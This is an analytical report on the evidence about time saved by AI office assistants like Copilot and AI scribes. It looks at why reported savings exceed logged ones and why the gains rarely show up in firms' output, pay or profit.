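The study with the strongest design comes from Microsoft, which sells the assistant it tested. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft worked with 66 large firms that put forward 7,137 workers, a random half of whom received Copilot. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's software records of time spent in email, meetings and documents, so it did not rely on estimates. The records also covered the months before the trial.

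The largest change was in time spent on email. The average worker had been spending 11.7 hours a week on it, and workers given Copilot spent 1.3 hours less. They replied to about as many conversations as before, so they don't seem to have saved the time by neglecting email.

Meetings did not get shorter or fewer, even though people used Copilot most in Teams, Microsoft's video-meeting program. Time spent in Word didn't fall either, and people completed about the same number of documents. But documents with several contributors had taken about 12 days on average, and regular Copilot users finished them about three days sooner. The three days are calendar time, which is a poor measure of how many hours people worked on each document.

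Dillon and colleagues suggest that people changed the parts of their work they could change alone. Anyone can reorganise their own inbox, but shortening a meeting requires everyone's agreement, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot.

Many of the licences went largely unused. On average, workers used Copilot in 41% of the weeks, and 10% never used it. In the first weeks 55% of workers used it, but this settled at about 37% by the last two months. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a worker's firm predicted their use much better than their industry or previous work habits did.

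The trial's most quoted result is larger: regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, saved 3.6 hours of email a week, or 31%. The researchers couldn't get this by comparing regular users with everyone else, because people who take to a new tool differ from people who don't. They worked backwards from the lottery. Winning a licence raised the share of regular users by roughly 36 percentage points, and email time fell by 1.29 hours on average across everyone who won one. If the whole fall came from those 36%, each of them saved:

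1.29 hours ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours a week

But someone who used Copilot in a third of the weeks probably saved some time too, so 3.6 hours is probably an upper estimate for regular users.

The estimated saving also depends on how email time is defined. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the experiment covering 56 firms, counted only the time people spent reading emails. Workers given Copilot saved 12 minutes a week, and regular users saved 31. The later paper counts whole sessions in Outlook, Microsoft's email program. A session ends when someone goes 15 minutes without opening another email, so it includes time spent writing replies and short gaps between emails. Copilot users bunched their email into fewer sessions, which would reduce the measured time even if each message took as long as before. The true saving for the average licence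 holder is probably between 12 and 77 minutes a week.

Microsoft has an interest in the result. Most of the researchers work there, and its marketing team recruited the firms, which were large and keen to try Copilot early. Random assignment and automatic records make it hard to bias the comparison itself, and the researchers published several unfavourable results, such as the lack of change in meetings. Microsoft's interest is more likely to have affected which firms took part and which measures got attention. Some workers without licences obtained Copilot anyway or could use ChatGPT, which would make the measured effect too small.

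Microsoft has also promoted the UK government's trial, pointing out that nine of the 12 departments kept their licences. That shows the departments thought Copilot worth keeping, but it doesn't make the 26-minute figure any more reliable.

### Reported and logged savings

The table puts the results into minutes per working day.

| Study | People measured | Minutes saved per working day | Source of the estimate |
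|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Transformation Agency | Volunteers | About 60, on three kinds of task | Users' own estimates |
| Government Digital Service | Survey respondents | 26 | Users' own estimates |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Survey respondents | 19 per task, or 10–12 without adjusting for interest in AI | Comparison with non-users' answers |
| Department for Business and Trade | Diarists | About 56, or 24 after corrections | Users' estimates for each task |
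| Dillon and colleagues, email sessions | Everyone given a licence | About 15 | Software records and random assignment |
| Dillon and colleagues, email sessions | Regular users | Up to 43 | Software records and random assignment |
| Dillon and colleagues, reading email | Everyone given a licence | About 2.5 | Software records and random assignment |
| Dillon and colleagues, reading email | Regular users | About 6 | Software records and random assignment |

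The civil servants reported saving 26 minutes, while the average licence holder in the software records saved 15 at most. This doesn't necessarily mean that people exaggerate, because most of the civil servants who answered the survey used Copilot several times a week and are more fairly compared with regular users. Regular users' logged saving on email was anywhere from 6 to 43 minutes, a range that includes 26.

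The records also miss some savings. If Copilot condenses a 60-page report and the reader skips the original, Microsoft's measures of email, meetings and Word may show no change. If a worker saves an hour on one document and uses it to improve another, total time in Word stays the same, so a survey answer that reports savings and a software record that shows none can both be right.

Reported savings therefore exceed logged savings for at least two reasons. People seem to overstate savings on particular tasks, as the Excel test suggests, and they forget to subtract the time spent on work they did only because Copilot made it easy. The larger reason is that surveys mostly reach people who use the tool, while an organisation pays for every licence. A saving of 10 to 15 minutes a day per licence, and perhaps 25 for a regular user, would fit most of the evidence from these trials. The 18 minutes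 in the worked example is then about right for someone who uses the tool, as long as the calculation also allows for the many people who don't.

### What has changed since

All of these trials tested tools from 2023 to early 2025, and official reports on them are still coming out. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), published in September 2026, evaluates an in-house assistant that the department tested between December 2024 and March 2025. The poor results for spreadsheets and slides are probably the most out of date, because models have improved most at longer jobs with several steps. The savings on summaries and drafts are less likely to have changed much, since models could already do that work.

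A more recent survey of workers gives a result close to the earlier estimate. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* reports that people who had used generative AI in the previous week spent 3.8% less time working, or about an hour and a half of a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including nonusers, the reduction was 1.4%.

The figure for users is almost exactly the 3.75% in the worked example, but it covers all uses of AI at work and is based on what people remembered.

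Time savings vary widely around the average. About half of the users in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reported saving almost no time. A small group reported savings of more than 20%, and a few people said AI made their work take longer, perhaps because they were still learning to use it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of promised and measured gains, describes similarly uneven gains in other fields. In a study of 5,172 customer-support workers, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average, but most of the gain went to less experienced and less skilled staff.

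Large organisations still plan around averages. *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the health service decided on the rollout after a trial with 30,000 people reported savings of 43 minutes a day. If use varies as much among NHS staff as it did in Microsoft's trial, the average saving per licence will be much smaller.

Research staff seem to get less from office assistants than administrators do, at least at first. Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, surveyed employees at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation that had given 550 people Copilot. On a scale from −3 to 3, administrative staff rated its usefulness at 0.94 in late 2024, and scientists rated it at 0.42. By spring 2025 the ratings had risen to 1.35 and 1.09, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Microsoft updated Copilot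 eight times in between, so either the scientists had learned to use it or the tool had improved. Each round of the survey had only about 100 respondents, and neither measured time saved.

#### Clinical note-taking

Doctors' notes are a good test of AI on routine work, because hospital record systems log how long doctors spend on them. Like Copilot, the software that drafts these notes, often called an AI scribe, saves less time in studies that are closer to ordinary practice and use better comparisons.

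In simulated consultations, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that doctors spent 69% less time on notes with an AI scribe, but their consultations were not significantly shorter overall. In a real emergency department, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a 28% reduction in time spent on notes, or about 73 seconds per patient. At that rate, a doctor who used the tool for all 20 patients in an eight-hour shift would save about 24 minutes. But doctors chose when to use it, and they may have avoided it for the patients whose notes were hardest to write.

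Studies without a comparison group can greatly overstate how much time an AI tool saves. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which those who used an AI scribe cut their time on notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit. Physicians in the same setting who didn't use one went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. The scribe users saved 30 seconds per visit, but they would probably have saved 18 of those seconds without the tool, so the scribe itself probably saved 12.

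Larger and more recent studies still find a saving. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a study across several sites in which doctors spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. It also cites a randomised trial in which two AI scribes improved doctors' well-being. The review *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the time savings go mainly to doctors who were slow at writing notes, while efficient ones gain very little.

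Some hospitals employ people to write notes during consultations. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a programme at two emergency departments that cut doctors' documentation time by 36%. The AI software's reduction was 28%, so its advantage over a human scribe is more likely to be cost than speed.

#### Agents

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), IT administrators worked on the rules that decide who can sign in to a company's systems. Those with an AI agent finished four tasks in 43% less time with the same accuracy. On the task that looked hardest, merging overlapping rules, they took 60% less time and more of them got the answer right.

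These savings are much larger than any in the Copilot trials, but the researchers chose the tasks, and the agent was built for that work. A normal week also contains meetings, interruptions and jobs that the agent can't do, so the overall savings may be much smaller. In the Copilot trials, the tool cut the time taken to summarise a report by more than two thirds in a test session, but saved the average licence holder perhaps a quarter of an hour a day.

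Minutes per task also become a poor measure once people supervise agents instead of doing the work themselves. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, ran in August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers. Workers in the treatment group supervised an AI agent as it answered suitable chats, and they handled the rest themselves. A ten-minute chat may then take one minute of a worker's attention, or nearly all ten if the agent keeps making mistakes, and you can't tell which from the length of the chat.

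People outside software development have taken up OpenAI's Codex quickly and are starting to work in the same way. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), the number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. These figures come from OpenAI's own usage data, which don't include the time people spent checking the agents' work. For long tasks, that checking could take up much of the time saved.

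## Why saved time may not become output or profit

Suppose an AI office assistant saves the average licence holder 10 to 15 minutes a day. For the employer to benefit, the worker has to spend that time on other work, and that work has to produce something extra that somebody needs. The organisation then has to earn more or spend less as a result.

Time can go missing at each step. Imagine 32 office workers who each save 15 minutes a day, which adds up to eight hours, or one full-time job. The figures after the first line are invented, to show how the losses build up:

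- The team saves 8 hours.
- It uses 6 of them for other work. The other 2 vanish in gaps too short to fill.
- 4 hours produce something extra, while 2 go on correcting the AI's mistakes or on work that then sits in someone else's queue.
- 2 of those 4 hours produce something that somebody needed.
- 1 hour's worth reaches the accounts as extra revenue or lower costs.

Only an eighth of the saved time ends up as money, even though no step loses more than half. The steps can also increase a saving. If a manager whose approval everybody is waiting for saves 15 minutes, the team could gain much more than that.

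### What people do with the minutes

Fifteen minutes saved in a day rarely come all at once. Someone who saves two minutes on one email and three on the next may not have time to start anything else in between. In interviews for the Department for Business and Trade, some Copilot users said they had used the saved time for more strategic work, while others had used it for training or a lunchtime walk. A walk may be good for staff, but it doesn't add to the department's output.

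Most people say they put the saved time to use. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots can help a lot, such as accounting, marketing and teaching. Of the chatbot users, 85% said they moved saved time to other job tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. About 30% spent longer on the task that AI had sped up. People may not like admitting to idle time in a survey, but the loss at this step is probably smaller than the quarter in the invented example.

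Checking the AI's work takes up some of the time it saves. The News International's *European Central Bank survey unearths surprising numbers about AI* (2026) reports that 56% of euro-zone workers who use AI on the job said it helped them get more done. Their most common complaints were that checking or correcting the results took time and that AI was of limited use for some tasks.

How much checking AI output needs depends on the task. In diaries that staff kept for the Department for Business and Trade, checking took less time with Copilot for 51% of the emails they wrote, but more time for 30% of presentations and 29% of code reviews. Staff recorded how long each whole task took, so the department's estimates of time saved probably allow for the user's own checking, but they can't allow for checking by anyone else.

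An employer can also profit from saved time by paying for fewer hours. Together, the 32 workers save the equivalent of one job, but each still has 97% of their old work to do. The employer would have to reassign tasks across the whole team before it could leave a post empty. That is easier in a call centre, where most staff can take most calls, than in an office where each person looks after different clients or policies.

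So far, few employers have cut jobs in this way. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. Only 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year. A year earlier, 32% had expected it to.

### Bottlenecks and unneeded documents

Faster drafting doesn't help if the next step is slow, as with Novo Nordisk's study reports. Paul Cheek, who teaches at MIT and runs the AI-Driven Enterprise Institute, says in *Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix* (Stoller, 2026) that engineering and product teams have made AI part of their work, but human resources, legal and finance departments generally lag behind and hold the others up. A marketing manager might write a job advert in five minutes and then wait three weeks for someone to approve the salary.

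Cheek's solution is to rebuild a whole process at once. In a hypothetical example, AI agents draft the salary guidance, post the job, screen the applications and schedule the interviews, and a human approves each stage. Hiring someone then takes days instead of weeks or months.

Much of what those slow departments do is routine office work, so this argument partly supports using AI for routine tasks. An hour saved in human resources may be worth more than an hour saved in marketing if marketing is waiting for human resources. But giving everyone the same assistant doesn't direct the savings to where they matter most.

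Some of the extra output goes unread. If nobody reads an end-of-year report, writing it in one hour instead of four still frees three hours. Spending those hours on three more such reports gains nothing, even though in a survey the worker would appear four times as productive. In the government diaries, staff did this on a small scale when they made pictures and brainstormed ideas only because Copilot was there.

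### What the business department could detect

The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that Copilot raised productivity, but critics of office assistants can easily make too much of this. Measuring productivity wasn't a main aim of the evaluation, so the analysts collected little data on it. They took no measurements before the pilot and used staff without Copilot only for interviews and short test tasks.

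The evidence on productivity came mainly from six colleagues without licences, five in a focus group and one by email. They had not noticed people with Copilot becoming more productive. But even the department's more engaged users saved only about 24 minutes a day, or roughly 5% of their time. Few people would notice a colleague getting 5% more done, especially if they couldn't see some of the extra work.

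The study could probably have detected a dramatic change, such as a team clearing a backlog, but it had almost no chance of detecting a 5% gain. A better design would need to count what staff produce. It isn't obvious what to count in a department that mostly writes policy advice, because writing twice as many briefings for ministers would not necessarily be an improvement.

### Costs that fall on readers

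AI has made text much faster to write, but people still have to read it. Suppose someone saves 20 minutes by using AI to write a briefing note, but the note is a page longer than necessary. If ten colleagues each spend three extra minutes reading it, they lose 30 minutes in total, which is more than the writer saved. A survey of Copilot users would count the writer's 20 minutes but miss the time the readers lost.

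A mistake can take a reader longer to fix than it would have taken the writer. A colleague who finds a wrong figure or a vague recommendation has to work out what the writer meant before correcting it, and usually knows less about the subject. The writer might never hear about the correction and would honestly report saving time.

In the Danish survey, Humlum and Vestergaard found that 4% of people who had never used a chatbot had new work because of AI. For teachers the figure was 10%, and most of the new work was monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. These shares are small, and they don't show how many hours the work took. They also date from late 2024, when fewer people used AI and the models produced shorter documents.

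Other jobs that involve judging people's writing, such as recruitment, may follow the same pattern as teaching. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and a recruiter spends five minutes on each application, which takes a little over eight hours. If AI leads everyone to apply for three times as many jobs, the recruiter gets 300 applications and needs 25 hours. The company still hires one person, and the applicants as a group are no better off because there are no more jobs than before. The recruiter also learns less from each letter, since a well-written one used to be a sign of effort.

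Complaints are different, because some of the extra ones AI makes possible are worth having. A tenant with a real grievance who would once have given up can now send the council a clear letter. Answering it costs the council money, so the tenant's use of AI looks like a loss in its accounts, even though the tenant may finally get the heating repaired. Other complaints will be weak cases that AI has made long and legalistic, and a public body often has to answer those too.

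Organisations can use AI to sort and summarise incoming material, which limits the time staff spend on it. But if the sender's AI expands five points into two pages and the recipient's AI condenses them back to five points, both people may report that they saved time, even though sending the original five points would have been quicker.

These burdens are harder to measure than the writer's savings because they fall in small amounts on many people who never chose to use the tool. The known effects on non-users aren't big enough to cancel out the savings, but they are a good reason to discount any estimate based only on users.

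In the McKinsey survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 47% of midlevel managers and staff without management duties had experienced at least one negative effect of using AI at work, against 31% of executives and senior managers. The listed effects included feeling overwhelmed by the volume of AI output and pressured to take on more work. Senior leaders planning an AI rollout are therefore likely to see less of this than the people below them.

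### The training value of dull work

Using AI for routine work may also keep people from developing expertise, an effect that would take years to appear. *In Defense of Drudgery* (2025), a commentary from the US research organisation RAND, points out that all exceptional programmers started as middling ones. If AI takes over middling programmers' routine work, it removes the way the best ones learned. The commentary also argues that people who do their own literature searches come across ideas they weren't looking for and learn to spot claims that don't add up. Its author has seen researchers cite the same incorrect information for decades.

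The same author learned technical drawing with a pencil and an eraser, and thinks it is good that computer-aided design made this obsolete. So a dull task is good training only if it teaches something the person will need later. Formatting a report probably doesn't, but reading and summarising forty routine case files might, because a trainee lawyer who has done it knows what a normal case looks like and will notice an odd one.

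The limited evidence so far mostly points the other way, at least in the short term. AI helped the less experienced customer-support workers most. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish chatbot users were more likely than similar non-users to have changed occupation since chatbots arrived, mostly into IT support and clerical jobs. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. AI may therefore let people start doing a job sooner.

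That doesn't show whether they will be good at it in ten years, or able to tell when the AI is wrong. Those skills may matter less if AI keeps improving. RAND's March 2025 commentary assumed that research tools could not spot errors in the literature, which is a much less safe assumption about today's models. The worry is plausible, but nobody can yet estimate the size of the problem reliably, and a three-month trial would not detect it.

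### Pay and hours in Denmark

If AI made workers much more productive, some of the gain might show up in their pay or hours. Surveys are a poor way to measure these, but Denmark keeps monthly records of both. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to their survey to these records up to December 2024. They compared how much pay had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, for chatbot users and for similar people who didn't use chatbots. Comparing changes removes fixed differences between the groups, such as users having been better paid to start with.

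The average effect of chatbots on earnings, hours and hourly wages was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2%. Even people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains earned no more than they otherwise would have. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change how many people they employed or how much they spent on wages.

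The study provides strong evidence about pay and employment but much weaker evidence about output. In an earlier version (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), the estimated average time saving was 3%. If workers had received half of that as higher pay, their earnings would have risen by 1.5%, a rise too small for the later version to rule out. Employers might also have kept the whole gain. The researchers could not check this because the company accounts available to them stopped in 2022.

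Hours would also stay the same if people filled the saved time with other tasks, as 85% of users said they did. But by the end of 2024, Danish employers that encouraged chatbots weren't spending less on wages than those that didn't, so any financial gain had to come from more or better output, or from buying less from outside suppliers.

The records also stop before agents became common. An agent that finishes a whole job could affect hours and hiring in ways that a chatbot for shortening emails does not.

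### What executives see in their results

Executives can see revenue and costs that workers can't. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped recruit most of the firms, and the executives weren't paid to respond, which reduces the risk of impostors.

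Of those surveyed, 89% said AI had made no difference to their firm's labour productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. The researchers counted a small gain as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, which gave an average gain of 0.29%. Of the firms surveyed, 69% were using AI. Even if every firm that reported an effect was an AI user, about five in six users would have seen no effect.

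The 0.29% figure is rough. An executive whose firm had gained 0.5% might well have answered "no impact", which would make the average too low. The survey also covered all kinds of AI, and only 41% of the firms used language models to generate text.

The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, almost five times as much as in the previous three. Their forecasts of their own sales have been accurate, which is a reason to take this seriously. But twice as many people in McKinsey's survey expected AI to shrink their workforce as later said it had. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), by the academic Mark Ma, reports no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and productivity.

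The gap between personal and company gains is clearest in McKinsey's survey from May and June 2026. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 80% of respondents who used AI at work said it had improved their own productivity. But only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. About 6% were what McKinsey calls high performers, who credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and described its impact as significant. These last two shares had barely changed in a year, although the share of organisations using AI at scale had risen from 38% to 44%.

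These numbers are less reliable than they look. The 80% includes anyone who felt even a slight improvement. Nearly three quarters of respondents to that question were executives or senior managers, so the figure doesn't really represent ordinary employees. McKinsey also sells advice on getting value from AI, so a gap between what individuals gain and what companies gain is good for its business. Still, the gap is too wide to be explained by wording alone.

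An example shows how both answers can be true. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million and an operating profit of $10 million, and pays its office staff $20 million. If AI saves 3% of the staff's time, the company pays $600,000 for that time, which equals 6% of its profit. If all of that became profit, the company would pass McKinsey's 5% mark. If only an eighth did, as in the invented example, the gain would be $75,000, or 0.75% of profit, before the cost of the tools. That is too small to distinguish from normal yearly changes in profit, even though every member of staff might truthfully say that AI had made them more productive.

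McKinsey's figures for separate departments suggest where more of the saved time leads to lower costs. Tinkoff and colleagues asked people whose organisations used AI in a given department whether it had cut that department's costs in the past year. About 41% said yes for supply chain management and 38% for service operations. Knowledge management, which includes finding and summarising what an organisation knows, had the lowest share, at 25%.

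Supply chain and service departments handle large numbers of similar orders and cases, and their managers usually know what each one costs. If staff start handling 10% more, managers can see the change and adjust the budget. Hardly anyone counts searches and summaries this way. Both kinds of work are routine, which suggests that time saved by AI office assistants is hard to turn into output or profit more because the savings are thinly spread than because of the kind of work.

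### Counting projects with a financial result

Stoller reports that AIDE, Cheek's institute, looked at nearly 17,000 AI projects at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, and that 3% had a stated financial result, such as lower costs or new revenue. Among the 479 projects that named Anthropic or Claude, the share was about 2.5%, or roughly 12 projects. When companies reported a benefit, it was mostly time saved.

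The count does not mean that 97% of projects earned nothing. Companies don't have to publish the results of each project, and a saving of $100,000 is too small for a company with revenue in the billions to mention. Some projects will be too new to have results. Others may be earning money in ways the company would rather not reveal to competitors.

But companies also have reasons to advertise success, particularly when investors keep asking about the returns on their AI spending. If a tenth of the projects had produced large gains, companies would probably have reported a figure for more than 3% of projects. The count is therefore reasonable evidence that large gains are rare, but very little evidence about small ones.

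*Beyond the Buzz*, an analysis of S&P 500 earnings calls from the start of 2024 to mid-2025 by the consultancy One North, found a much higher share, with companies reporting tangible returns from AI 21% of the time. Companies choose which projects to mention on earnings calls, and a tangible return is probably a looser test than a financial result. Both counts cover the same group of companies, so the sevenfold difference shows how much the result depends on what each count includes.

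One North also found that projects were most likely to produce returns when they improved back-office procedures with mature techniques, such as document processing. That again favours routine work, though One North's list also includes code generation.

Domino's, the pizza chain, is one of the few companies with a figure for its savings from AI. It used to pay outside consultants thousands of dollars a month to track competitors' prices and promotions. According to Brainbase Labs, which runs the AI agents that replaced them, Domino's now spends $20 to $30 a week. The figure comes from the supplier, but it is believable because the work follows a known pattern and the information is public.

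Replacing an outside service with AI also avoids most of the steps at which saved time is lost. Domino's already needed the output, so it saved money as soon as the consultants stopped sending invoices, without having to find a use for spare minutes. Cheek is less impressed, and says that far too many organisations are finding short-term wins of this sort, such as dropping outside vendors or laying people off. For the company, though, replacing an outside bill is probably the surest way to turn routine AI into profit.

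The total saving depends on how many such bills a company has. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build its own with AI coding tools. That saving is just as direct, but the work is software development and often needs a stronger model than price tracking does.

### Gains that the accounts miss

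People who use AI office assistants often say that their work has got better as well as faster. In the Australian government's trial, 61% of users thought Copilot had improved the quality of their work, according to the report's chapter *Productivity*. About 65% of managers saw a positive effect on the quality and efficiency of their teams. Among the euro-zone workers, The News International reports that 47% cited better quality and 56% cited getting more done.

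Better quality can be worth money. A clearer letter saves a follow-up phone call, and a better summary might prevent a bad decision. Half of the respondents in McKinsey's survey said AI helped them make better decisions. But people are poor judges of their own decisions, and a company would struggle to trace one good decision to a summary. Quality gains are even harder to measure in government, because statisticians often value public services at what they cost to provide. A department that gave better advice on the same budget would add nothing to measured output.

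Job satisfaction also matters, even if output doesn't rise. In the Department for Business and Trade pilot, 60% of the diarists said Copilot had made them more satisfied at work, though the pilot had no comparison group and a fifth of the diarists didn't answer the question. One interviewee with a hearing disability had needed to concentrate completely in every meeting, but with Copilot could take a sip of water without fear of missing something. Neurodivergent staff were more likely than others to recommend the tool. An employer might benefit if such people stayed longer or took less sick leave, but the three-month pilot was too short to show that.

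Finance executives also credit AI with larger productivity gains than their own revenue and staffing estimates imply. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 finance executives in the United States near the end of 2025. Those at firms with at least 500 employees thought AI had raised output per worker by 2.1% that year. But they also thought it had raised revenue by 1.0% and left staff numbers unchanged, which implies that revenue per worker rose by about 1%. At smaller firms, the estimated gain in output per worker was 1.7%, and the implied gain in revenue per worker was about 0.5%.

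Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects delays in revenue and quality improvements that sales figures don't yet capture. That would strengthen the case for routine work, since the gains would be real but not yet visible. The executives could also be overestimating output per worker, just as the staff who kept diaries seem to have overestimated how much Copilot helped with their spreadsheets. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. I expect both play a part, but neither explains why most firms in the larger surveys saw no effect at all.

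AI's effects on productivity aren't clear in national statistics either, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), though companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board judge that AI has had a small effect on US productivity growth so far. They think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

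Baslandze and colleagues found in the finance executives' answers that gains in revenue per worker were linked mainly to better products and to reaching or serving customers better. They found no robust link between those gains and gains in operating efficiency. Taken at face value, this weakens the case for using AI on routine office work, though improving a product is still far short of a breakthrough.

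But revenue per worker leaves out some of the best routine savings. When Domino's replaced its consultants, its sales and number of employees stayed the same, so its revenue per worker did too. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, which leaves out such savings as well. Operating profit includes them, which may be one reason 37% of McKinsey's respondents saw an effect on profit while only 11% of the executives in the four-country survey saw one on productivity. The samples also differ, since more than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with at least $1 billion in yearly revenue, which have more bills from outside suppliers to replace.

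## Why large firms and governments are slow to gain

Large organisations are ahead of small ones in buying AI, but few can show a result in their accounts. This lag can be any of three delays. An organisation may not have the tools yet, it may have them but most of its staff hardly use them, or staff may use them every day while the work still passes through the same steps, queues and approvals as before. Buying more licences helps with the first delay but not the second.

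### Having the tools

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share that did rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the latest six surveys and found much higher use at large firms, with 40.7% for those with at least 250 staff against 23.3% for those with one to four.

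Census figures on AI use from before November 2025 are far lower than later ones, probably mostly because the Bureau was asking a narrower question. It asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) contrasts with simple tasks like drafting emails, so it missed much of the routine office work that firms were doing with AI. About 12% of large firms said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the new one, on AI in any business function, by February 2026. On 19 October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its wording to comply with an executive order, so later results may not be comparable either.

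In the European Union, 20% of businesses with at least ten staff used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to Eurostat figures reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The share was around 55% for large firms and 17% for small ones, according to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*. That gap of 38 percentage points was up from 24 in 2023, by AI World's count. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics found that 35% of firms with ten or more staff used AI in June 2026, nearly three times the share in late 2023.

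| Source | Businesses covered | All | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied and Willison, from Census data | US employers, early October 2026 | 24.6% | 40.7% |
| The Brussels Times and The Next Web, from Eurostat data | EU firms with 10 or more staff, 2025 | 20% | About 55% |
| ONS | UK firms with 10 or more staff, June 2026 | 35% | 49% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries, answers from executives, to January 2026 | 69% | – |
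| Tinkoff and colleagues | Organisations in McKinsey's survey, mid-2026 | Nearly 90% | – |

The last two rows are much higher partly because of who answered. The ONS notes that the executives' survey found AI at 71% of UK firms, twice the ONS's own figure. An executive who knows that one team uses an image generator may truthfully say yes for the whole company. Payment records measure purchases rather than use. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites the payments company Ramp, 55.9% of whose US business customers paid for an AI product in September 2026, and points out that a payment doesn't prove anybody used the product. The Census figures are the best guide to ordinary American firms, though only about 10% of the businesses the Bureau contacted answered its special AI questionnaire last winter (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*).

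Firms that decide against AI seldom think it useless. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce, reports that among EU firms that had considered AI but not adopted it, about 70% lacked the expertise, 54% were unsure about the law, and only 18% thought AI would not be useful. These percentages leave out firms that never considered AI, some of which presumably saw no use for it.

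Only a small share of all large EU firms cite each of the same obstacles. Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* that 10.3% cite missing expertise, 9.3% worries about data protection, 8.1% unclear legal consequences and 6.0% incompatible systems. More than half of large EU firms already have AI, so a shortage of tools can't be the main reason so few big companies see an effect on their profits.

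### Using them

In June 2026 ONS asked UK firms for the first time how extensively they used AI. Only 10% of adopters with ten or more staff said they used it extensively. The share was 9% among adopters with at least 250 staff and 17% among those with fewer than ten. Large firms are more likely to have AI, but large adopters seem less likely to use it heavily. Many of them said they didn't know how extensively they used it, which is understandable given their size. ONS treats these answers as early indications.

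American adopters also use AI narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Evans sees the same pattern inside big companies that gave everyone Copilot. A few people use it a lot, a larger group use it a couple of times a week, and many of the rest hardly use it at all. He compares this to giving every employee a PC and the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet in 1983. That was sensible, but it didn't make invoice processing efficient, because nobody had worked out how the spreadsheet fitted each person's work that week.

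Some AI use never appears in company figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts AI use at 18% of US firms at the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals in a separate survey said they used generative AI for work. Part of the gap exists because large firms, which employ more people, are more likely to use AI. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the 18% to 32%. The rest of the gap probably includes people who use AI without their employer's involvement.

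*Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) examines the split between employer-led and employee-led use as a possible reason why AI has done little for overall productivity so far. This is plausible because an analyst who pastes figures into a personal chatbot account may finish early, but the company can't redesign a process around a tool it doesn't know about.

### Changing the work

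In McKinsey's survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 54% of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in yearly revenue said they were scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third at smaller ones. The share of large organisations scaling AI agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. But the tool respondents most often reported scaling was the chatbot, which an organisation can give to every employee without changing how it works.

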